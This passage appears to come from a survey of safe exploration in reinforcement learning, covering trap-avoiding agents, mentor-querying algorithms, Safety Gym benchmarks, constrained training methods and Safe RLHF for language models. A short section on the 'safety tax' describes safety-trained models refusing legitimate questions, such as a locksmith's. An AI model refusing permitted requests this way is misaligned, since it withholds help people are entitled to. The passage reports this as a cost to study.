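Most regret guarantees assume there are no traps. In bandit problems, each action's expected reward is bounded, so no single try loses more than a fixed amount. In tasks with several steps, the agent usually either returns to the start after each episode, as in the CMDP algorithms above, or can get from any state to any other. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives a simple example where neither is true, a steep slope that a machine can go down but not climb back up.

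Some researchers instead compare the agent with the best it could still do from its present state. By that measure, an agent in a trap loses nothing, because no action would help it.

Algorithms that rely on these assumptions are dangerous where the assumptions fail. Kosoy points out that an algorithm with low regret of this kind across a wide enough range of environments eventually enters every trap it encounters. A robot that tries a fatal action on 1% of its visits to some state has a 37% chance of surviving 100 visits and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

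### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, require that if someone stops the exploration at a random moment, the agent can return to its starting state with probability at least δ. The designer chooses δ, the safety level.

Moldovan and Abbeel require a single return policy that works with probability δ, averaged over all the environments the agent considers possible. Having some way back is not enough, because an agent that knows the way home is either up or left, but not which, may still choose wrongly. A list of forbidden states or actions would not be enough either, because safety also depends on how often the agent takes an action, so an action with a 1% chance of breaking the robot may be acceptable once but not a hundred times.

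Deciding whether such a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. It first finds the best policy for returning home, then looks for the most informative exploration from which that policy would still bring the agent back.

A simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map, so a larger number means it learned more.

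| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no safety requirement) | 3,214 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |

The rover learned most at an intermediate safety level. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as it did at even the strictest level in the table. Among the safe explorers, however, raising δ from 0.70 to 0.98 reduced learning by nearly 80%, and at δ = 1 the rover could not explore safely.

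The rover could explore safely because it had a rough map from orbit and could measure slopes from a distance. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also relies on information about places the agent has not visited. Its algorithm starts from states known to be safe, expands that set cautiously, and makes sure the agent can get back. Neither method helps in Kosoy's example, where the agent can learn about an action only by taking it.

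### Agents that explore until they break

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent, which never stops exploring, ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Such an agent eventually does about as well as possible from wherever it is, in every environment that a computer could simulate. It can meet this standard even after falling into a trap, because it is judged only on what it can still achieve. The result follows from a more general proof that every conceivable event either happens or becomes permanently unreachable for the agent. Cohen and colleagues call the inability to self-destruct incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that can no longer damage itself has lost most of its abilities.

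An agent that must be optimal in every possible environment can never permanently give up on a course of action. Suppose it gives up on one after 50 tries. In some possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but the 51st try would have brought the highest reward forever, so the agent would not be optimal there. The same argument applies to any other number of tries. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

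The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that received it would have no reason to keep exploring. The result holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents that researchers had designed by then.

A designer can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent that chooses between a reliable action, which always earns 0.5, and a doubtful one, which earns nothing at first but may start to earn 1 at some unknown time. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the doubtful action never earning anything. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the doubtful action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent has tried it again at step 100 and earned nothing, another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it and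 misses any reward it might later have brought.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to act with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the long run, it earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability of asking goes to zero. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where one cell in five contained a trap that reduced reward by 30 units in every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee let the mentor act in 6.7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Relying on the mentor makes exploration safe, but Mentee could still enter a trap by acting on a mistaken belief.

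### Leaving doubtful actions to an advisor

Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for an agent that can let an advisor choose an action for it. The bound requires that the advisor never take an action that destroys long-run value, and that in every state it take a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The advisor may otherwise choose poorly, and the agent can learn to outperform it.

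The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and discards any that become very unlikely. From time to time it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, weighted by current belief, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose and observes the result.

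Kosoy uses discounted rewards, so T here stands for 1/(1−γ). Regret is of order T^(3/4), and the agent leaves on the order of T^(1/4) choices to the advisor. For T = 1,000,000, these come to about 32,000 units of reward and 32 choices.

The factors left out of those figures are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and a loss of 9 units from a recoverable mistake, Kosoy's formula multiplies the regret by about 134, to 4.2 million, which is more than all the reward available. If we ignore a further constant, the bound becomes informative only when T exceeds about 320 million. The factor also grows with N^1.5, and the method needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

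### When chances of survival multiply

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use such a list. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and chooses an action. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run.

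The product of rewards is a much stricter measure than their sum. Suppose the mentor's payoff is always 1 and the agent's is 0.999. Over a million rounds, the agent's ordinary regret is 1,000, the square root of the number of rounds, which would be a good result in a bandit problem. But its probability of survival is 0.999 to the power of a million, or about e^(−1000). For a 99% chance of survival, its losses over the entire run must total no more than about 0.01.

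In any round the agent can ask the mentor, who shows what to do with the current input. Asking makes the agent safer but takes up the mentor's time. The agent never observes payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as T grows.

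They also assume that answers carry over to similar inputs, which they call local generalization. If the agent copies the mentor's answer to an earlier input at distance r from the current one, its payoff is at most L × r lower than the mentor's answer to the current input would give. With L = 1, copying the answer to an input 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point of risk.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this help, worst-case regret in the general problem goes to 1 if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question goes to zero. This means that in some problems the agent is almost certain not to survive, even though the mentor is certain to. The result holds even if the inputs are independent random draws and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

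### Ten thousand separate guesses

The proof constructs such a problem. Let T be 1,000,000 and L be 1, and let the agent ask at most 1,000 questions. Each input is a random number between 0 and 1. That range has 10,000 equal sections, and a fair coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is right there.

The right action has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff falls to 1 − 1/20,000 in the middle, so on average it adds a risk of 1/40,000. Local generalization does not allow a steeper fall. Because both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, each section can have its own right action, and an answer in one section gives no information about the next. The agent's chances then follow in four steps:

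1. With 1,000 questions, the agent can find the right action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000.
2. Each section receives about 100 inputs, so the agent guesses in about 900,000 rounds.
3. On average, half of the guesses are wrong, which makes 450,000 wrong actions.
4. Their risks add up to 450,000/40,000 = 11.25. The agent survives with a probability of about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

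The mentor knows the right action everywhere and survives for certain.

Taking the wrong action in all 100 rounds of a section adds only about 0.25% to the agent's risk. The agent fails because it takes a risk of this size in thousands of sections. The general proof uses looser estimates, and for these numbers it shows only that the probability of survival is at most about one half.

The same calculation shows how many questions would be enough. With q questions, the most dangerous number of sections is 2q, and the probability of survival is about e^(−T/(32q)). With 1,000 questions, this is e^(−31), even lower than before. With 10,000 it is 4%, and with 100,000 it is 73%, or somewhat higher if the agent can foresee which sections will come up most often. An agent that asks in every tenth round may therefore still have about one chance in four of a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.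 If the share of rounds with a question goes to zero, T/q grows without limit and the probability of survival goes to zero.

### Mentors whose policy can be learned

In that problem, the mentor's policy could be any of 2^10,000 combinations, so the agent cannot predict an answer it has not received. Real mentors usually follow some pattern. If a doctor operates whenever a reading is above some threshold, the agent can infer many other answers from one.

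The VC dimension of a class of policies measures how much freedom the class allows. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. It is 10,000 in the problem above and 1 for the doctor's threshold. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can become both safe and self-sufficient under these conditions:

- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's.
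- Either this class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, meaning that they do not concentrate too heavily in any small region, or the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on the best learner.
- Local generalization holds, and the agent can measure the distance between inputs. It does not have to know L.

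In the doctor's threshold example, an adversary could keep choosing readings in the range where the agent is still unsure, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. But if the readings are smooth, few fall in that range once it is narrow.

The algorithm limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class. It usually acts on a policy drawn according to these weights, but at random times it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that would have acted differently. To limit the risk of each mistake, it also checks, before acting, for the nearest earlier input where the mentor took the action it is about to take. If that input is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor.

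Over a million rounds with one-dimensional inputs, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks for help in about one round in ten. It makes about 100 mistakes and copies answers only from inputs at most 0.0001 away. Each mistake therefore adds a risk of at most 0.0001, and together they add at most 1%.

With n numbers in each input, the number of questions over T rounds scales as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the bound on the added risk scales as T^(−1/(2n+1)). Both the share of rounds with a question and the added risk go to zero for every n, but extremely slowly when n is large. At n = 10, the agent asks about 720,000 questions in a million rounds, and the bound still allows its probability of survival to be 52 percentage points below the mentor's. The share of rounds with a question falls to one in ten only after 10^42 rounds, while a machine making a billion decisions a second since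 the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^27.

The main difficulty is that, for almost every input the agent might meet, it needs an answer for a nearby input. If inputs range from 0 to 1 in each dimension, spacing the answers 0.1 apart takes about 10 questions in one dimension and 10 billion in ten. A description of a patient or a road may need many more than ten numbers. A better algorithm might need fewer questions, but even if questions are guaranteed to become rare in the limit, the agent may still need too many in a run of realistic length.

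### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent that only has to survive has no reason to do anything useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also require the agent to earn reward, in an environment with infinitely many states and no resets, where some moves cannot be undone. They compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. If the agent falls into a trap and the mentor would have stayed in a good region, the whole difference in reward counts as regret.

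Their proof turns a guarantee about survival into one about reward. Whenever the agent acts differently from the mentor, there is some chance that it ends up in a state the mentor would not have reached. Local generalization limits that chance just as it limited the risk of catastrophe. If the chances add up to R over the run, and such a departure can reduce reward by at most about one unit in each of T rounds, regret is at most about T × R. The survival guarantee makes R go to zero, so regret per round does too.

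The paper also reduces the number of questions to order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the same order as the regret. The table compares the two algorithms over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers in each input | Questions, 2024 | Added risk, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Added risk, 2025 | Lost reward, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 32,000 | 3% | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 6% | 100,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
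| 10 | 720,000 | 52% | 534,000 | 53% | 534,000 |

The later algorithm makes fewer queries but has a weaker bound on risk, so part of the reduction comes from accepting more danger. When each input contains ten numbers, the agent could lose more than half of the million units of available reward.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and it requires heavy computation. The algorithm currently learns only from answers it asks for, so records of the mentor's past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions.

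This algorithm guarantees only the mentor's level of reward, so if the mentor avoids a profitable action out of excessive caution, the agent may never take it. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor, provided that the true environment is on its finite list.

### Without a mentor

If a mentor is too expensive or too slow to answer in time, a partial map of the environment can serve as a substitute. The learning methods in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* assume that the agent knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. With such a map, an agent can work out which moves are irreversible before it makes any of them, but not whether they lead to a better or worse region.

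Another substitute is the option to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent can either abstain, which always earns 0 and yields no information, or commit to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works well for one familiar input and that its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

Abstaining does not help if every input is far from the familiar one. Suppose a million inputs each lie a million units from the familiar input, and the reward can fall by 1 per unit of distance. Committing might earn 1 every time, or lose 999,999 on the first attempt. An agent that always abstains misses a million units of reward in the first case, while an agent that commits even once loses nearly as much in the second. Either way, regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

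The paper also gives an algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The algorithm explores only within a trusted distance of the familiar input, and even there it abstains wherever its data show that committing does harm. The trusted distance grows with the planned length of the run, because a longer run can tolerate larger mistakes. As when the agent can ask a mentor, the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is mainly useful when a few numbers can describe each input.

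## Simulated robots trained under safety constraints

The guarantees for agents that ask a mentor weaken quickly once each input has more than a few numbers. A simulated robot in the standard safety tests may receive 88 numbers at every step, and a neural network chooses its actions. The proven bounds are of little use here, so researchers train the robot with and without a safety constraint and compare the results.

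### Tasks, hazards and cost limits

The usual tests derive from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It has three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places, while avoiding pillars, fragile vases, moving objects and circles on the floor called hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise one safe route.

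The return is the total reward the robot earns in an episode by making progress on its task. The cost is the number of steps in which it does something unsafe. As in a constrained Markov decision process, the average cost per episode has a limit, usually 25.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final return, the final cost and the average cost over all of training, which includes harm done while learning. Suppose an agent has a cost of 100 per episode for the first fifth of its training and 20 after that. It finishes within the limit of 25, but its average over the run is 36. Much of the later work compares only final figures.

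In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after one of its software components lost support. They added robots, speed limits and a library of 16 algorithms.

### Penalties, constrained updates and shields

Lagrangian training is often the most practical method, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Like Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm, it uses an adjustable penalty λ for each unit of cost. If λ rises by 0.01 for each unit of cost above the limit and falls by 0.01 for each unit below it, then with a limit of 25, a cost of 48 raises λ by 0.23 and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05.

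The penalty keeps rising while the robot's safety cost is over the limit, so the penalty is often too high by the time the cost comes down. The robot then becomes overcautious, the penalty falls, and risky shortcuts again bring more reward than penalty. Ji and colleagues found that these swings became smaller when the penalty also responded to how fast the cost was changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller to reduce the swings.

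*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows penalties between zero and the maximum. In the standard formulation, the exact best penalty for a given policy is one of those two extremes, so a small change in cost can switch it from one to the other. In several settings of HASARD, another benchmark, the method earned more reward at a lower cost than a human baseline.

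Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) makes a small change to the policy at each update. It picks the change with the highest predicted return among those it predicts will keep cost within the limit. If no small change meets the limit, CPO ignores reward and picks the change that lowers cost the most. These predictions are approximate, so the real cost can still exceed the limit.

A shield, also called a safety filter, checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, often the nearest. If speeds up to 0.4 are safe and the policy proposes 0.9, the robot drives at 0.4. A shield can prevent harm from the start of training, but only if the designer can tell in advance which actions are safe.

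### Return lost and cost removed on one task

Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), with their Lagrangian versions and with CPO. They were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

Ji and colleagues later tested OpenAI's code on PointGoal1, in which the Point robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 65% of unconstrained PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian achieved 66%, both with an average cost below the limit of 25. CPO achieved 81% but did not reduce the cost, which was 1.99 times the limit, compared with 1.93 times for unconstrained PPO.

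The table shows how eight methods from Ji and colleagues' library performed on the same task. To meet the limit, a method must have a cost about 48% lower than unconstrained PPO's.

| Method | How it applies the limit | Return lost | Cost removed | Final cost as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | penalty | 53% | 22% | 150% |
| FOCOPS | constrained update | 44% | 32% | 132% |
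| CPO | constrained update | 22% | 43% | 110% |
| CPPO-PID | penalty | 69% | 46% | 105% |
| RCPO | penalty | 47% | 49% | 99% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | penalty | 28% | 53% | 91% |
| PCPO | constrained update | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| CUP | constrained update | 54% | 62% | 73% |

Methods that reduce cost more do not always lose more return. PPO-Lagrangian lost more than half its return and still exceeded the limit by a wide margin, while TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit and lost 28%. Part of that difference may come from the underlying algorithms, because PPO-Lagrangian differs from plain PPO only in its penalty, while TRPO-Lagrangian also differs in how it updates its policy.

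### How much of the loss is lasting

In PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian met the safety limit and earned 72% of PPO's return, so the lasting loss, which is the gap between PPO and the best safe policy, is at most 28%. CUP also met the limit but earned 54% less than PPO, so at least 26 percentage points of its loss came from failing to find a better safe policy.

Speed limits give a different pattern. In Ji and colleagues' six velocity tasks, a robot gets more reward for running faster, but its cost rises when it exceeds a set speed. PPO-Lagrangian removed 98% of the cost and lost 45% of the return. In the task with the four-legged Ant robot, all eight constrained methods met the limit, and seven of them kept between 51% and 55% of PPO's return. Because such different algorithms had such similar returns, the speed limit itself is the most likely cause of the loss. If so, more training would recover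 little of it.

Human drivers offer another way to separate the two losses. For *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people steering with a keyboard, collecting 40 demonstrations of each of four tasks. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, receives the rewards but not the costs. It estimates how closely each situation resembles those in the demonstrations and lowers the value of actions in unfamiliar ones. The table gives average returns, with costs in brackets, for SafeQIL, the human demonstrations and SAC (soft actor-critic), the unconstrained algorithm that SafeQIL builds on. The researchers tested both algorithms after training, over 40 episodes for each of three training runs, so the figures exclude violations during training.

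| Task | SAC, unconstrained | SafeQIL | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 (49) | 5.3 (34) | 11.4 (0) |
| PointCircle2 | 58.8 (392) | 27.1 (29) | 24.3 (0) |
| CarButton1 | 19.5 (299) | −3.8 (70) | 14.1 (0) |
| CarPush2 | 1.5 (245) | −0.6 (57) | 7.5 (0) |

In PointGoal1, SafeQIL earned 81% less return than SAC and incurred 30% less safety cost. The demonstrations earned twice SafeQIL's return with no unsafe steps, so at least some of SafeQIL's lost return was avoidable.

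In CarButton1, the Car robot has to press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving objects. SafeQIL earned 23.3 less than SAC there, while the demonstrations earned only 5.4 less than SAC and incurred no safety cost. At least three quarters of SafeQIL's loss was therefore not necessary for safety. Algorithms that observe the safety costs, which SafeQIL does not, also fail at this task. All eight constrained methods that Ji and colleagues tested earned 8% or less of PPO's return, and six still exceeded the cost limit.

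These comparisons measure the lasting loss against the return SAC achieved, so the loss would be larger against a better unconstrained agent. In CarPush2, where the robot pushes a box, SAC earned only a fifth as much return as the harmless demonstrations. It had clearly not learned the task well, so its return is a poor measure of how much return the constraint rules out.

### When the limit is zero

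In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set the cost limit to zero, because allowing an average of 25 unsafe steps makes no sense if each one stands for a collision with a person. They trained each policy for 20 million steps, with five runs per method. At 60 decisions a second, that would take a real robot nearly four days without a break. They assume training happens in simulation, so they judge the safety of the finished policy, not the harm done during training.

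Under several older methods, the robot became safer by no longer doing the task. The table shows the results for PointGoal2, which has more hazards than PointGoal1. A robot that stood still would earn a reward of about 0.

| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
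| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

The comparison includes no unconstrained agent, so it doesn't measure the share of return each method lost to the constraint. SB-TRPO's return was 67% lower than that of CUP, the method with the highest return, and its cost was 84% lower.

A small example from the same paper explains CPO's collapse. A robot can enter a room where one action earns a reward and another does harm. Because the robot sometimes chooses the harmful action at first, CPO makes updates that only reduce harm, and the quickest way to do that is to keep the robot out of the room. The robot never learns to enter more often and choose the rewarded action. If it starts out entering half the time and the discount factor is 0.9, its return can never exceed 0.45, although the best safe policy earns 0.9.

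SB-TRPO is a variant of TRPO in which each update must achieve only a set share of the available cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, so that it can also increase reward. In the room example, this lets the robot learn to avoid the harmful action rather than the room itself. Raising the share above 75% makes the policy safer but lowers its return.

Penalty methods have a different problem when the cost limit is zero. The cost can never fall below the limit, so the penalty weight λ can only rise. The robot may stay unsafe for a long time if λ starts low, or stay overcautious permanently if it starts high.

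In a task with a one-legged robot called Hopper, SB-TRPO, CPO and C-TRPO all avoided safety violations in nearly every episode. The average return was 860 for SB-TRPO and 880 for CPO, but 4.2 for C-TRPO. The limit of zero violations can't explain C-TRPO's low return, since the other two methods met the same limit with returns about 200 times as high.

Wagner and colleagues also raised the limit for the older methods from zero to 15. On the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe and their returns did not rise substantially, so the zero limit had reduced their returns only slightly. On the harder tasks, returns rose modestly and safety clearly fell.

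### Staying within the limit throughout training

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, measure violations during training by the largest cost at any point in the run. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. This policy has the same role as the safe baseline in the theoretical work.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total would reach the limit, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, with a limit of 25 and a cost of 10 so far, the robot may take an action with an estimated future cost of 12, but not one with an estimate of 16.

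SOOPER also learns from imagined episodes in a model of the environment. An imagined episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to step in, and the robot receives only the reward that policy would have earned from then on. The robot therefore learns to seek safe routes that earn more reward than the cautious policy.

In five simulated tasks where the starting policy came from an inaccurate simulator, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training. The three methods compared with it began with the same policy, but each exceeded the limit in at least one task. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's return in five runs without exceeding the limit. The researchers compared it only with other constrained methods, so their results show how much learning improved a safe policy, but not how much return an unrestricted learner would have achieved.

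For PointGoal1, SOOPER's cautious policy came from 2 million recorded steps. Any harm done while collecting them happened before the count began.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead draws many plausible models of how the robot moves and requires each new policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in all of them. In two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the algorithm met the limit in every training episode and came close to the best possible return, so learning safely caused little lasting loss of return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

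The algorithm also limits the performance it loses to exploration by departing from the policy that looks best only when that policy would yield too little new information. On the pendulum task, it reached a good policy sooner than a method that only explored for its first three or five episodes. On a race car like the one in Wendl and colleagues' experiment, it improved on the starting policy in three runs and stayed within the collision limit.

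### When a shield helps the learner

Designers often add a safety filter only after training. The policy has no experience of the filter's corrections, and may keep proposing actions that the filter has to replace. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) instead used the filter during training, in simulation and with a small real drone. The policy learned to take the filter into account, and its performance improved.

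*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to satisfy the constraints directly. This result applies only to the end of training. Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues warn in *ActSafe* (2024) that a filter can make exploration during training arbitrarily bad, because it keeps the robot safe without directing it towards anything useful to learn. A filter that also blocks harmless actions may rule out the best safe policy.

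In some tasks, a safety requirement speeds up learning by blocking useless actions, as it did for Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, report a similar gain in Atari games, where the agent had only 100,000 steps to learn each game. The learner can propose any action, and a shield replaces each forbidden one with the nearest permitted action. The agent's average score was 45% higher than that of earlier methods that also combine recorded games with new play. In Bank Heist, it scored 1,582, compared with 543 for RLPD, the method it extends. The new agent also selects training data differently, so the shield may account for only part of the gain.

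### Tuning, chance and simulated harm

Even a well-designed comparison depends on tuning that could not be done safely on a real robot. Ray and colleagues note that a fixed penalty produces an unsafe agent if it is too small and may prevent the agent from learning anything if it is too large. No formula gives the right value in advance, so designers find it by trial and error. Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty automatically, but its starting value and step size still need tuning. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned SafeQIL and its competitors to improve the balance between return and cost. Benchmark results do not count failed tuning attempts, which are harmless in simulation but could each cause damage on a real robot.

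How an algorithm is implemented can matter as much as its design. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on PointGoal1. One achieved 78% of PPO's return with a cost 1.10 times the limit, another achieved 81% at 1.99 times the limit, and the third achieved 28% at 2.05 times the limit. Some methods in the PointGoal1 table differ from each other by much less than these implementations do.

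Chance also has a large effect. SafeQIL's average cost in CarButton1 was 70, with a standard deviation of 73 across three runs. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained with a Lagrangian penalty had a lower cost in an Ant task than one trained without it. But the first agent's cost was already lower with the penalty set to zero, and turning the penalty on raised it. Comparing only the two finished agents would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the penalty.

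Safety constraints can appear to improve performance when the unconstrained agent is weak. On PointPush1, Ji and colleagues' RCPO agent achieved 5.3 times the return of unconstrained PPO while staying within the safety limit. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have learned the task badly.

The costs are crude. A hazard in Safety Gym is a mark on the floor, and driving across it does nothing to the robot. In the standard setting, each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost, however serious the interaction is, so a cost of 25 could mean one slow drive through a hazard or 25 separate collisions. Ji and colleagues caution that results from these simulations may not carry over to complex real systems.

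An average limit also hides how unsafe steps are distributed across episodes. On PointGoal2, SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 was below the usual limit of 25, but 32% of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes averaged about 56 unsafe steps each.

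## Language models after safety training

Unlike a robot learning on a real street, which can do damage as it learns, a language model in training mostly writes answers for raters and grading programs, so its harmful answers seldom reach anyone who could act on them. The safety limit therefore applies mainly to the finished model's answers, as strict and relaxed feasibility applied only to the learner's final policy.

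Developers first train a language model to predict a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it in several further stages (post-training). Safety training is usually the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The safety tax, also called the alignment tax, is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up by making a system safer. For language models, researchers usually measure it as the drop in benchmark scores after safety training.

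That figure combines two kinds of loss. The first is the loss of answers to legitimate questions, which remains however well the training works. If a developer trains a model not to explain how to open a certain lock because too many burglars would ask, a locksmith with the same question gets no answer either. The second is forgetting. Safety training changes the same parameters that the model uses for everything else, so the model can get worse at tasks unrelated to safety.

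A model that refuses every harmful request could still solve every mathematics problem it solved before, because none of those problems is harmful. A lower mathematics score after safety training is therefore a fault of the training method, unless the model is too small to learn both mathematics and refusal.

### Harmlessness as a constraint

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters who can give only one preference per pair sometimes have to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, when a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

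In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. From these data, one model learns a reward R for helpfulness, and another learns a cost C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

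Ideally, the language model would earn the highest average reward while keeping C at or below zero for every answer to every prompt. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

average of C + d ≤ 0.

The designer chooses d, and a larger d requires a lower average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this limit on average cost turns RLHF into a constrained Markov decision process. Many harmless answers can offset one very harmful answer in the average, as with the delivery robot's damage.

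Training then maximises R − λC, where λ is the same kind of adjustable Lagrangian penalty that researchers use for simulated robots.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Before the second and third rounds, they attacked the model to find new prompts that produced harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, by 364 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, they would prefer its answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time.

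Training for harmlessness may still have made the model less helpful than it would otherwise have been. The training also rewarded helpfulness, and Alpaca-7B had never had such training, so it is as weak a benchmark as the robot that had not learned to push a box. Measuring any lasting loss would require comparing the model with one trained just as long for helpfulness alone.

Dai and colleagues' experiment shows that a badly chosen penalty wastes performance. They also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adjustable penalty.

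*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model cannot forget anything, although its answers may still get worse.

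### Accuracy lost by reasoning models

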